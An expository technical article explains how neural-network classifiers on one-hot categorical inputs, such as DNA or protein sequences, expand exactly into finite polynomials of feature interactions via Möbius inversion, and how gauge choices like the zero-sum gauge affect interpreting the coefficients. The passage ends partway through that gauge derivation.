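# Expanding neural-network classifiers on categorical inputs as polynomials of feature interactions

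## Classifiers with categorical inputs and what a global explanation is

A neural-network classifier takes a description of an object and returns a probability for each of several classes. In many applications the description consists entirely of categories, such as the letters of a DNA sequence, the amino acids along a protein, or the boxes ticked on a form. The score that the network gives to a class then equals a finite sum of a constant and terms for single features, pairs of features, triples, and so on up to all the features together. In *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, Stefano Zamuner and Paolo De Los Rios (2021) proposed reading the numbers in this sum as strengths of interaction between features and classes, much as physicists describe a material by the interactions between its particles. They wanted one description of a trained network that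 holds for all its inputs, whereas most methods explain one prediction at a time.

### Categorical features and one-hot encoding

A categorical feature is an input that takes one of a fixed set of values. For example, a position in a DNA sequence can be A, C, G or T. Networks compute with numbers, so the letters need a numerical encoding. Simply numbering them (A = 1, C = 2, G = 3, T = 4) works badly because it gives the letters an order they don't have and places T three times as far from A as C is. The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* makes the same point about the labels dog, cat and chicken, and recommends the standard remedy, one-hot encoding.

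One-hot encoding represents a feature with $n$ categories as $n$ bits, of which exactly one is 1. For DNA a common choice, which appears for instance in *ETNet*, a 2025 paper on interactions between regulatory stretches of DNA, is A = 1000, C = 0100, G = 0010 and T = 0001. The three-letter sequence GAT then becomes twelve bits:

$$\underbrace{0\,0\,1\,0}_{\text{G}}\;\;\underbrace{1\,0\,0\,0}_{\text{A}}\;\;\underbrace{0\,0\,0\,1}_{\text{T}}$$

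Any two different letters now differ in exactly two bits, so no letter sits closer to one than to another.

Twelve bits can form $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ patterns, but there are only $4^3 = 64$ three-letter DNA sequences. The 64 patterns that encode these sequences are the valid inputs, meaning bit vectors in which every one-hot feature has exactly one bit set. Each of the other 4,032 patterns has at least one position with no letter or more than one, so it corresponds to no DNA sequence. A network will still return an output for these patterns because it only does arithmetic on the bits.

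Real inputs can be far longer. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts gene activity and many other measurements from DNA, takes up to $2^{20}$ letters (a little over a million), according to its Hugging Face model card. One-hot encoding uses four bits per letter, so the longest input is about 4.2 million bits.

A feature with only two values doesn't need one-hot encoding. A black-or-white pixel can enter a network as a single bit, 0 for black and 1 for white, so the vector of all zeros represents an entirely black image, which is a valid input. If each pixel instead gets two bits, one for black and one for white, the vector of all zeros represents an image whose pixels have no colour, which is not a valid input. Likewise, twelve zeros in the DNA example represent three positions with no letters.

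This distinction matters because Zamuner and De Los Rios compute their coefficients by starting from the all-zero vector, which they call "non valid". Under some encodings, however, an all-zero input can occur. *ETNet* encodes an unknown letter as four zeros, so an unreadable stretch of DNA becomes an all-zero input.

The bits of one feature also depend on each other. If the G bit at a position is 1, the A bit there must be 0. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, warn that treating the bits as separate variables means studying "fictitious interactions" that come from the coding alone. It is therefore safer to treat GAT as three features than as twelve separate bits.

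### From bits to probabilities

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how the bits become a prediction. Each unit in the hidden layer multiplies every input bit by a number, the weight for that bit, and adds up the products together with one further number, the bias. With one-hot inputs nearly all of the products are zero. For the sequence GAT, hidden unit $k$ is left with

$$u_k = b_k + w_{k,1}^{\text{G}} + w_{k,2}^{\text{A}} + w_{k,3}^{\text{T}},$$

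where $b_k$ is the bias and $w_{k,1}^{\text{G}}$ is the weight for a G in position 1. The unit then applies an activation function $f$ to this total, which gives $h_k = f(u_k)$.

The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* surveys the common activation functions. The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which the chapter calls the most popular choice, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. None of these functions has a straight-line graph. If $f$ returned its input unchanged, each letter would add a fixed amount to the result regardless of the other letters.

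A single tanh unit shows the difference. It has bias 0, a weight of 1 for G in position 1, a weight of 1 for A in position 2, and weights of 0 for everything else. When the second letter is not A, a G in position 1 raises the output from 0 to $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. When the second letter is A, the output is already 0.76 without the G, and the G raises it only to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. The G therefore adds 0.76 in one sequence and 0.20 in the other. This dependence of one feature's effect on another feature is called an interaction.

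A second set of weights and biases combines the hidden units into one score for each class:

$$l_c = a_c + \sum_k v_{c,k}\, h_k .$$

These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\,l_c}}{\sum_d e^{\,l_d}} .$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Raising one logit alone by 1 multiplies the odds of that class against any other by $e$, about 2.7. A good reason to explain logits rather than probabilities is that a given contribution to a logit always multiplies these odds by the same factor, while its effect on the probability depends on the other logits.

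Deeper networks repeat the hidden step several times before computing the logits. In every case a training algorithm adjusts the weights and biases until the predicted probabilities fit a set of examples with known classes.

The weights are in a sense a complete account of the network, but not one that anybody can use. One of the networks that Zamuner and De Los Rios trained classifies images of handwritten digits. It is small by modern standards, with 784 input pixels and a single hidden layer of 800 tanh units. Even so, more than 600,000 weights lead into the hidden layer, and no single weight shows how a given pixel affects the network's output for the digit 3.

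### Explaining one prediction and explaining the whole function

Methods for explaining trained networks are broadly either local or global. Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, an introduction from the research lab of the French data protection authority, define local methods as those that draw on the characteristics of one particular input. Global methods concern the general functioning of the model and rest on principles that stay the same for every input. A local method gives a per-input explanation, which answers questions such as "Why did the network give this sequence such a high score?"

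*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) examines a mutation that occurs in some leukaemias and switches on a cancer gene called TAL1. To find which DNA letters near the mutation were responsible for the model's prediction, the researchers changed letters in the input and recorded how the predicted activity of TAL1 changed. They did this for both the normal and the mutated sequence. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site had any predicted effect on the gene. In the mutated sequence, the mutation had created a binding site for a protein called MYB, and that site raised the predicted activity. A second short pattern nearby also affected the prediction, but only in the mutated sequence.

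Both explanations are correct, but they differ on whether the second pattern matters because each holds only for its own sequence. A reader who had only the first would conclude that the pattern has no effect. Only a global explanation, which covers every sequence the model could receive, can show whether the pattern ever acts by itself or only in combination with other patterns, and which ones.

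"Global" also has a weaker sense. Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, in the chapter *Methods Overview*, describes global methods as those that capture a model's average behaviour across a dataset. Averages are useful, especially for debugging, but they can hide how one feature's effect depends on another. Suppose an A in position 2 raises a score by 1 after a G and lowers it by 1 after a C, and the data contain only these two cases, equally often. The average effect of the A is zero, as if the network ignored it. Zamuner and De Los Rios use "global" in the stronger sense of a single formula that returns the network's output for any input, which keeps both effects.

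### The proposal of 2021

Zamuner and De Los Rios, who work in statistical biophysics at EPFL in Lausanne, gave two reasons for wanting to understand trained networks. First, people cannot supervise or correct a decision they cannot follow, which is a serious problem in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Second, a network that nobody understands is little help to anyone who wants to learn about the problem itself. The second reason fits their own field, where a network that predicts the amino acids in a protein might have learned something about which parts of the protein influence each other.

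As the two physicists describe them, existing methods either take derivatives of the output at a given input or alter that input and measure the change. Both kinds describe the classifier only near that input. To describe the whole function, the physicists restricted themselves to classifiers whose inputs are all categorical and whose activation functions are infinitely differentiable, meaning that derivatives of every order exist. Tanh and the sigmoid qualify, but ReLU does not, because it has a corner at zero. They need this condition because their derivation uses a Taylor series. The result also holds for ReLU networks, since any function of finitely many bits has an expansion of this form.

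Write $x_i^{\alpha}$ for the bit that is 1 when feature $i$ has category $\alpha$. The logit of class $c$ is then

$$l_c(\mathbf{x}) = W_c + \sum_i \sum_{\alpha} W_{i,c}^{\alpha}\, x_i^{\alpha} + \sum_{i<j} \sum_{\alpha,\beta} W_{ij,c}^{\alpha\beta}\, x_i^{\alpha} x_j^{\beta} + \cdots$$

and the sum stops at the term that involves all the features at once. Each $W$ is a coefficient. The order of a term is the number of different features in it, so the second group of terms above is first order and the third group is second order. A product of bits equals 1 only when every category in it is present and is 0 otherwise, so for any particular input most of the sum vanishes. For GAT eight terms remain:

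$$l_c = W_c + W_{1,c}^{\text{G}} + W_{2,c}^{\text{A}} + W_{3,c}^{\text{T}} + W_{12,c}^{\text{GA}} + W_{13,c}^{\text{GT}} + W_{23,c}^{\text{AT}} + W_{123,c}^{\text{GAT}} .$$

The toy unit from before fits this pattern. If its output is the logit, one set of coefficients that works is 0.76 for the G, 0.76 for the A, −0.56 for the pair GA, and 0 for everything else. For GAT, these add up to 0.96, which matches the unit's output. For GCT, only the G counts, so the sum is 0.76. The pair coefficient is negative because the G and A together add less to the logit than the sum of what each adds alone, and this single coefficient describes their interaction for all 64 sequences.

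Zamuner and De Los Rios call such a coefficient a coupling. The larger its absolute value, the more strongly that feature or combination of features influences the class. The output of any layer, including a hidden one, can be expanded in the same way, but the expansion of the logits is the one relevant to the classification.

The full sum is large even for short inputs. For three DNA letters it has 125 coefficients per class, nearly twice the number of possible sequences, so the network's scores on real sequences cannot determine them all. For an input as long as AlphaGenome's, the second-order terms alone would number almost nine trillion for each output. Zamuner and De Los Rios acknowledge that computing the complete expansion is infeasible in most cases, and in practice they keep the first two orders. How much their method explains about a given network therefore depends on how much of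 the network's behaviour those two orders capture.

Expansions of this kind have a longer history under other names. In statistics, functional ANOVA splits a function into an average, single-feature effects and interactions. Ferrere and colleagues trace it back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. In physics, the Potts model describes particles that each take one of several states, with pairs of particles contributing to the total energy. In genetics, *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls the full sum an all-order interaction model. Versions cut off after the first or second order are commonly used to relate DNA and protein sequences to what they do.

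## Why the sum is finite and exact, and how its coefficients are computed

The expansion of a classifier with categorical inputs has finitely many terms because its inputs are bits, and it gives the network's output exactly. A smooth function of real numbers usually needs infinitely many powers. Zamuner and De Los Rios derived this result from a Taylor series, which requires smooth activation functions and, strictly speaking, small weights. A simpler argument about sets of bits requires neither and also gives a way to compute the coefficients of any network.

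Below, $f$ is the function to expand, such as the logit of one class, and $\varphi$ is the activation function of a hidden unit.

### Powers of a bit

A Taylor series writes a function as a sum of powers of its argument. Around zero, the series for tanh begins

$$\tanh u = u - \frac{u^3}{3} + \frac{2u^5}{15} - \frac{17u^7}{315} + \cdots$$

In a network, $u$ is itself a sum of a bias and weighted inputs. If the inputs are real numbers, raising this sum to higher and higher powers produces $x_1^2$, $x_1^3x_2$ and so on without end. A bit, however, equals all its positive powers, since $0^n = 0$ and $1^n = 1$. Mathematicians call this property idempotence. For two bits it gives

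$$(x_1+x_2)^2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2, \qquad (x_1+x_2)^3 = x_1 + x_2 + 6x_1x_2,$$

and every higher power also reduces to a combination of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$. From $N$ bits one can form only $2^N$ products without repeats (counting the empty product, 1), so the infinite series collapses to at most $2^N$ terms.

The remaining task is to add up what all the powers contribute to each product. Take a hidden unit with bias 0 and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $c_n$ be the number that multiplies $u^n$ in the series for $\varphi$. The power $(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)^n$ contributes $w_1^n$ to the term for $x_1$ and $w_2^n$ to the term for $x_2$. With both bits on, the whole power equals $(w_1+w_2)^n$, so the pair must account for the rest, $(w_1+w_2)^n - w_1^n - w_2^n$. Multiplying by $c_n$ and summing over $n$ turns each group of powers back into a value of $\varphi$:

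$$\sum_{n\ge1} c_n\left[(w_1+w_2)^n - w_1^n - w_2^n\right] = \varphi(w_1+w_2) - \varphi(w_1) - \varphi(w_2) + \varphi(0).$$

The infinitely many contributions reduce to four ordinary function values. Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, had already used this approach for restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn how probable different patterns of bits are.

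The derivation has a gap, though, because the Taylor series of tanh converges only when $|u| < \pi/2 \approx 1.57$. At $u = 2$, the first five partial sums are 2, −0.67, 3.60, −3.31 and 7.89, while the true value is 0.964. A hidden unit can easily reach a total of 2 when several of its bits are on, and the derivation then rearranges divergent series. The final formula is still correct for weights of any size, and it contains only values of $\varphi$.

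One way to close the gap is to replace the Taylor series with a polynomial. With $N$ input bits, the unit's total can take at most $2^N$ different values, so some polynomial equals $\varphi$ at all of them. Using it in place of $\varphi$ changes none of the unit's outputs. The powers of the bits collapse as before, but now every sum is finite. This version doesn't use derivatives, which suggests that $\varphi$ doesn't need to be smooth.

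### Every function of bits is a polynomial

A more direct argument avoids powers altogether. For any set $T$ of bits, write $f(T)$ for the output when exactly the bits in $T$ are on. The output for the all-zero vector is then $f(\varnothing)$. A candidate polynomial has one coefficient $a(S)$ for every set $S$ of bits, and this coefficient multiplies the product of the bits in $S$. When the bits in $T$ are on, the product equals 1 if $S$ lies entirely within $T$, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial therefore matches $f$ on every input exactly when

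$$f(T) = \sum_{S\subseteq T} a(S) \quad\text{for every set } T.$$

There are $2^N$ equations and $2^N$ unknown coefficients, and one can solve for them one at a time. The empty set gives $a(\varnothing) = f(\varnothing)$. A single bit $i$ gives $a(\{i\}) = f(\{i\}) - a(\varnothing)$. In the equation for a larger set $T$, every coefficient except $a(T)$ belongs to a smaller set and is already known. So a solution always exists, and there is only one. In explicit form it is

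$$a(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of bits in $S$.

This formula is known as Möbius inversion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, cite a 1964 work by Rota for it and note that it is closely related to the Harsanyi dividend (1963) in game theory. In their two-bit example, if the output is $\alpha$ with both bits off, $\beta$ with only the first on, $\gamma$ with only the second on and $\delta$ with both on, then the coefficients are $\alpha$, $\beta-\alpha$, $\gamma-\alpha$ and $\delta-\beta-\gamma+\alpha$.

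To check the general formula, insert it into the sum that should equal $f(U)$ for some set $U$. The value $f(T)$ then appears once for every set $S$ that contains $T$ and lies within $U$, with a plus or a minus sign depending on how many bits $S$ has beyond those in $T$. If $U$ has $m$ more bits than $T$, there are $\binom{m}{k}$ such sets with $k$ extra bits, and the signs add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom{m}{k}(-1)^k = (1-1)^m.$$

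This is 0 whenever $m$ is at least 1, and it is 1 when $m = 0$. Everything cancels except $f(U)$.

The coefficients are unique only because the polynomial has to match the network on all $2^N$ bit patterns, including the invalid ones. On valid one-hot inputs alone, many sets of coefficients give the same outputs.

The argument requires only that $f$ return a number for each pattern of bits, so it also applies to ReLU networks. For example, the ReLU unit $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals $x_1x_2$ for all binary inputs. In *Hierarchical Models as Marginals of Hierarchical Models*, Montúfar and Rauh (2015) applied Möbius inversion to soft-plus units, which compute $\log(1+e^u)$, a smoothed version of ReLU. They noted that their descriptions of the resulting polynomials also apply to ReLU.

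Their analysis of a unit with two inputs shows where the sign of a pair coefficient comes from. The soft-plus curve gets steeper as its input increases. If both weights are positive, each bit adds at least as much when the other is already on, so the pair coefficient is positive or zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the pair coefficient is negative or zero. Tanh flattens out for large totals, which is why the toy unit with weights of 1 for G and A had a pair coefficient of −0.56. A negative pair coefficient may therefore reflect only that a hidden unit is close to its maximum.

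Montúfar and Rauh also cite Younes's result that a single soft-plus unit, with suitable weights and bias, can have any desired coefficient on the product of all its inputs. A network with one hidden layer and few units can therefore contain large high-order terms.

The same formula also lets us interpret the coefficients as effects. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, call the difference $f(1)-f(0)$ the derivative of a function of one bit. A pair coefficient is then the change in one bit's effect when the other bit switches on, and a triple coefficient is the change in a pair's interaction when a third bit switches on. In both cases, the remaining bits stay at 0. With this definition, they recovered the formulas that Cossu and colleagues had derived for restricted Boltzmann machines, without using a series.

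The formula doesn't depend on what is inside the network, so researchers also apply it to large language models. In *Learning to Understand* (2024), Kang, Erginbas and colleagues used it on a version of the language model BERT that rates film reviews as positive or negative. Their input was the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and each bit recorded whether a word was present or masked. The words "never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative coefficient, but the coefficient for the two together was strongly positive. All the coefficients added up to +0.98, the model's score for the full sentence. Masking "never" removed every term that contained it, and the remaining terms added up to −0.96, the model's score for the masked sentence.

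*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses the same inversion with a second kind of term, which counts when at least one of its words is present rather than only when all of them are. In both cases the polynomial covers only the masked versions of one text, while the expansion of Zamuner and De Los Rios covers every input of the classifier.

### Closed forms and forward passes

For a network with one hidden layer, Möbius inversion gives short formulas. As before, hidden unit $k$ has bias $b_k$ and feeds into the logit of class $c$ with weight $v_{c,k}$, and the logit has its own bias $a_c$. Write $w_{k,i}$ for the unit's weight on bit $i$, numbering all the input bits in one list. Because the logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units, its coefficients are weighted sums of theirs:

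$$\begin{aligned}
W_c &= a_c + \sum_k v_{c,k}\,\varphi(b_k)\\
W_{i,c} &= \sum_k v_{c,k}\left[\varphi(b_k+w_{k,i}) - \varphi(b_k)\right]\\
W_{ij,c} &= \sum_k v_{c,k}\left[\varphi(b_k+w_{k,i}+w_{k,j}) - \varphi(b_k+w_{k,i}) - \varphi(b_k+w_{k,j}) + \varphi(b_k)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Zamuner and De Los Rios give these closed forms, and higher orders continue the alternating pattern. A coefficient depends on the biases and the weights of its own bits, but not on the weights of other bits. A unit with zero weight on a bit contributes nothing to any coefficient that involves that bit.

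Each pair of bits should enter the sum once, so the sum runs over $i<j$. The supplement to the 2021 paper instead sums over every $j$ and every $k \neq j$, which includes both $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$, although its pair coefficients are correct only if each pair counts once. Taken literally, its formula would give the toy unit an output of $0.76+0.76-2\times0.56 \approx 0.40$ with both letters present, when the true output is 0.96. Cossu and colleagues also sum over every ordering, but they divide the pair terms by 2 and the triple terms by 6. With one-hot inputs, the sum can also skip pairs of bits from the same feature, since no valid input has both of them on.

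The activation function determines whether the expansion stops early. If a unit squares its total, the bracket in the last formula reduces to $2w_{k,i}w_{k,j}$, and the corresponding expression for three or more bits is zero. Zamuner and De Los Rios used this in their work on proteins by training networks with a single hidden layer of squaring units, for which the second-order expansion is exact.

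For deeper networks the formulas become unwieldy, but Möbius inversion needs only outputs. The recipe is to run the network on artificial inputs and subtract. Let $i{:}\alpha$ mean that the bit for category $\alpha$ of feature $i$ is on and that every bit not mentioned is off. Then

$$W_{ij,c}^{\alpha\beta} = l_c(i{:}\alpha,\ j{:}\beta) - l_c(i{:}\alpha) - l_c(j{:}\beta) + l_c(\mathbf{0}).$$

For three-letter DNA sequences, the coefficient for G in position 1 and A in position 2 takes four runs:

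| Input to the network | Letters present | Sign of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0010 1000 0000 | G and A | + |
| 0010 0000 0000 | G only | − |
| 0000 1000 0000 | A only | − |
| 0000 0000 0000 | none | + |

All four inputs are invalid because position 3 has no letter, and the training data contained nothing like them. The identity still holds because it depends only on the network's outputs for these inputs.

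Each run returns the logits of all classes, and many coefficients share the same runs. For 784 single-bit inputs, the constant and the first two orders take 1 + 784 + 306,936 = 307,721 runs. The number of runs grows quickly with the order, and so does the effect of rounding. A coefficient of order $r$ combines $2^r$ outputs with alternating signs, so its error can be up to $2^r$ times the largest rounding error in a single output. This factor is 4 for a pair of bits and 1,024 for ten bits.

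### Derivatives at zero give different numbers

Zamuner and De Los Rios also give a second formula for the coefficients, but it is wrong in general and contradicts the closed forms in the same paper. It says that the coefficient of a pair is the derivative of the network's output with respect to both bits, taken at the all-zero vector, and it treats the other orders the same way. The formula would be convenient if it were correct, because standard software computes derivatives automatically.

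For a single bit $x$, a unit that computes $\tanh(2x)$ outputs 0 when the bit is off and $\tanh 2 \approx 0.964$ when it is on. The coefficient of $x$ must therefore be $\tanh 2$, which is also what the closed form gives. The derivative of $\tanh(2x)$ at zero is 2, which would be the wrong coefficient because it would predict an output of 2 when the bit is on, and the unit's output can never exceed 1.

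The error comes from treating the network and the polynomial as the same function, when they agree only where every input is exactly 0 or 1. The derivative of the polynomial at zero does equal its coefficient, but the derivative of the network can differ. For example, the curve $\tanh(2x)$ has slope 2 at zero, while the straight line $0.964x$ has slope 0.964. The ReLU unit $\max(0,\ x_1+x_2-1)$ is constantly zero near the all-zero vector, so all its derivatives there are zero, but its pair coefficient is 1.

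For small weights, the two methods nearly agree because $\varphi(b+w)-\varphi(b)$ is then close to $w$ times the slope of $\varphi$ at $b$. With squaring units, the derivative formula gives the correct pair coefficients but misses the $w^2$ term in each single-bit coefficient. Forward passes and the closed forms are exact in all these cases.

### A worked example with three bits

The smallest example that has every order up to the third is a network with three input bits and one tanh unit, with weights of 1, no biases and an output weight of 2:

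$$f = 2\tanh(x_1+x_2+x_3).$$

The output depends only on how many bits are on. It is 0 for none, 1.523 for one, 1.928 for two and 1.990 for three. Möbius inversion then gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{constant:}&\quad 0\\
\text{each single bit:}&\quad 1.523 - 0 = 1.523\\
\text{each pair:}&\quad 1.928 - 2(1.523) + 0 = -1.118\\
\text{the triple:}&\quad 1.990 - 3(1.928) + 3(1.523) - 0 = 0.776
\end{aligned}$$

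The results use unrounded values. As in the toy unit, the pair coefficient is negative, because a bit adds 1.523 alone but only 0.405 when another bit is already on. The triple coefficient is positive even though each additional bit adds less than the one before, because it measures how the third bit changes the interaction between the other two. That interaction is −1.118 with the third bit off. With the third bit on, the unit is already close to its maximum, so the other two bits each add less and their interaction shrinks to −0.343. The triple coefficient is the difference, 0.776.

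The next table compares the true output with the sum cut off after the first order and after the second. The last column uses the derivative formula for all three orders, which gives 2 for each single bit, 0 for each pair and −4 for the triple.

| Bits on | True output | First order | Second order | All orders from derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.523 | 1.523 | 1.523 | 2 |
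| 2 | 1.928 | 3.046 | 1.928 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.990 | 4.570 | 1.215 | 2 |

A sum cut off at second order is exact for inputs with at most two bits on, because every higher-order product is then zero. With three bits on, the first-order sum overshoots by 2.58, and the second-order sum falls short by exactly the triple coefficient. The derivative coefficients happen to give a close result with three bits on, but they are wrong with one or two. They also omit the pair interaction and give the triple coefficient the wrong sign.

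The full sum is exact, but its first few orders can be a poor approximation. With ten bits feeding the same unit and all of them on, the true output is 2.0, while the sum is 15.2 up to first order, −35.1 up to second order, and 58.0 up to third order. The errors cancel completely only when the last order is included. This matters especially for one-hot inputs, because a valid input always has one bit on for every feature. A protein with 100 positions always has 100 bits on, far from the all-zero vector where the low orders are accurate. The zero-vector coefficients are therefore an exact starting point, but truncating the sum can work poorly unless one first converts them to a different set.

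### What is lost with real-valued inputs

Zamuner and De Los Rios suggest that the first orders of a similar expansion could approximately describe networks with real-valued inputs. The full expansion would have infinitely many terms, and every input would appear with all its powers. In their view, this makes it impossible in principle to describe what each input feature contributes.

That conclusion is too strong. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that the alternating sum still works for real-valued inputs if one chooses a baseline value for each of them. A bit that is off then becomes an input at its baseline. In their example,

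$$F(x_1,x_2) = a + b\,x_1^2 + c\,\sin x_2 + d\,x_1x_2^2,$$

with baselines of zero, the method returns the constant $a$, the part $b\,x_1^2$ for the first input, $c\,\sin x_2$ for the second and $d\,x_1x_2^2$ for their interaction. The number of parts is still finite. The split is also unique, provided that each part vanishes whenever one of its inputs is at its baseline.

But the parts are now functions instead of numbers. If a function of one bit is zero when the bit is off, its value when the bit is on describes it completely. A function of a real number that is zero at the baseline can have any shape elsewhere, so no single coefficient can describe it.

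To get back to a list of numbers, one has to expand the parts in powers and cut the expansion off at some point. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) does this for trained networks with any number of hidden layers. It replaces the first layer's activation function with a truncated Taylor series around zero, which turns each unit into a polynomial of the inputs. The next layer takes weighted sums of these polynomials and applies its own truncated series, and so on up to the output. The highest power multiplies at each layer, so four hidden layers with third-order series produce terms of order up to $3^4 = 81$. In practice, the method therefore discards terms above a chosen order.

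The convergence problem was only a flaw in the derivation for bits, but it causes real errors here. The truncated series is accurate only while each hidden unit's weighted sum stays near zero. Morala and colleagues therefore scale all inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and, during training, constrain the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, including its bias, to add up to 1. With tanh units, no weighted sum can then exceed 1 in absolute value.

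They tested the effect of this constraint on artificial data generated from $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$ plus noise, using two networks with three hidden layers of 100 tanh units. The polynomial closely matched the predictions of the constrained network but not those of the other. The constraint slows learning, and it also means that the method works best on networks trained with the method in mind.

Even then, adding terms can make the approximation worse. Morala and colleagues trained a constrained network to predict which of seven forest types grows on a plot of land, using 54 variables such as elevation. First- and second-order polynomials chose the same type as the network for about 99.3% of the test plots. The third-order polynomial did so for only 95.3%, and its mean squared error on the logits was four to twelve times that of the second-order polynomial, depending on the forest type. Morala and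 colleagues explain that a longer Taylor series is accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. An expansion over bits can also be badly wrong at low orders, as the ten-bit example shows, but unlike a shortened series for real-valued inputs, it has a final order at which it is always exact.

Real-valued inputs can also be turned into categories before training. Zamuner and De Los Rios did this for greyscale images of handwritten digits, setting each pixel to 1 if it was brighter than the average at that position and to 0 otherwise. The network trained on these images reached 91.4% accuracy on held-out images, and using four brightness levels instead of two raised this to 92.3%. This process discards some detail, but the expansion of the resulting network is exact.

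## Many coefficient sets for one function, and how one is chosen

On valid one-hot inputs, infinitely many sets of coefficients give a classifier exactly the same outputs. A coefficient of 0.76 for a G in position 1 therefore means little unless we know which set it belongs to. Physicists call switching from one such set to another a gauge transformation, and a gauge is a rule that picks one set. Before interpreting any coefficients, Zamuner and De Los Rios chose the zero-sum gauge, which usually moves weight from high-order terms to low-order ones. Other gauges are useful for other questions about the same network, and they can make it look much simpler or much more complicated.

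### How weight moves between orders

The freedom exists because exactly one bit of each feature is on, so the bits of a feature always add up to 1:

$$\sum_\alpha x_i^\alpha = 1 .$$

Suppose someone adds 5 to the constant of a DNA classifier and subtracts 5 from all four coefficients of position 1. Every sequence has exactly one letter there, so every output gains 5 and loses 5. The same trick works one order up. Multiplying the identity for position 2 by the G bit of position 1 gives

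$$x_1^{\text{G}} = x_1^{\text{G}}x_2^{\text{A}} + x_1^{\text{G}}x_2^{\text{C}} + x_1^{\text{G}}x_2^{\text{G}} + x_1^{\text{G}}x_2^{\text{T}} .$$

A G in position 1 always comes with exactly one of the four letters in position 2. Subtracting any amount from the coefficient of that G and adding the same amount to each of the pair coefficients GA, GC, GG and GT therefore leaves the function unchanged.

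*Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives the smallest possible example, a sequence of one letter that is either A or B. Suppose the output is 0 for A and 2 for B. The constant and the coefficients of A and B can then be $(z, -z, 2-z)$ for any number $z$. Setting $z = 0$ gives (0, 0, 2). Setting $z = 1$ gives (1, −1, 1), where the two letter coefficients add up to zero and the constant is the average output.

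A polynomial in $L$ features with $q$ categories each has more coefficients than outputs to reproduce. Each coefficient corresponds to a pattern that gives every feature either one of its categories or a wild card that matches all of them. With $q+1$ options per feature, there are $(q+1)^L$ coefficients but only $q^L$ valid inputs. Posfai and colleagues work through three features with two categories each, which gives 1 constant, 6 single-feature coefficients, 12 pair coefficients and 8 triple coefficients. These 27 coefficients determine only 8 outputs, so 19 of them are free.

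Many coefficient sets still give the same function when the sum is truncated to single-feature and pair terms. For $L$ positions with $q$ possible values each, Cocco, Feinauer and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences*, count $L + \tfrac{L(L-1)}{2}(2q-1)$ parameters that can be set freely without changing the function. For four protein positions with 20 possible amino acids each, that is 238 of 2,481 coefficients.

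A feature that enters the network as a single bit has no such freedom, because both of its values are valid. Its coefficients still depend on which value is labeled 0, because they measure changes from that value.

### Two networks that no data can tell apart

The zero-vector expansion gives one definite set of coefficients because it computes them from a fixed set of forward passes. But the coefficients depend on how the network responds to invalid inputs, and the classification task does not constrain those responses.

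If we add a number $c$ to all of a hidden unit's weights for one feature and subtract $c$ from its bias $b$, the unit's total stays the same for every valid input, because each valid input uses exactly one of these weights. For the all-zero vector, however, the total changes from $b$ to $b-c$.

The toy unit from the first section, with bias 0 and weights of 1 for G in position 1 and A in position 2, shows how much can change. With $c=-1$, its bias becomes 1, its weight for G in position 1 becomes 0, and its weights for A, C and T in position 1 become −1. Both versions of the unit give the same output for all 64 sequences, but their zero-vector expansions differ:

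| Coefficient | Original unit | Altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.76 |
| G in position 1 | 0.76 | 0 |
| A, C or T in position 1 | 0 | −0.76 |
| A in position 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| G in position 1 with A in position 2 | −0.56 | 0 |
| A, C or T in position 1 with A in position 2 | 0 | 0.56 |

In the first column, the G raises the output and interferes with the A, while in the second it has no effect, alone or in combination. Both columns are correct, and both sum to 0.96 for GAT.

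Training doesn't determine $c$ either. Changing $c$ leaves the error on the training examples the same, so plain gradient descent never moves the weights in the direction that changes $c$, and part of the zero-vector expansion is left over from the random starting weights. A penalty on large weights would select a value for $c$, but for reasons unrelated to the classes. Anyone who wants to interpret the coefficients therefore needs a rule for choosing them that depends only on the outputs for valid inputs.

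### Deriving the zero-sum gauge

The zero-sum gauge requires coefficients to average to zero over the categories of each feature involved. Any set of coefficients up to second order can be converted to this gauge in three steps, working down from the pairwise coefficients. The formulas omit the class label $c$ because it plays no role here.

The coefficients of one pair of features form a table, with a row for each category of feature $i$ and a column for each category of feature $j$. Let $r_{ij}^{\alpha}$ be the average of row $\alpha$, $r_{ji}^{\beta}$ the average of column $\beta$, and $m_{ij}$ the average of the whole table. The new pair coefficients are

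$$\hat W_{ij}^{\alpha\beta} = W_{ij}^{\alpha\beta} - r_{ij}^{\alpha} - r_{ji}^{\beta} + m_{ij}.$$

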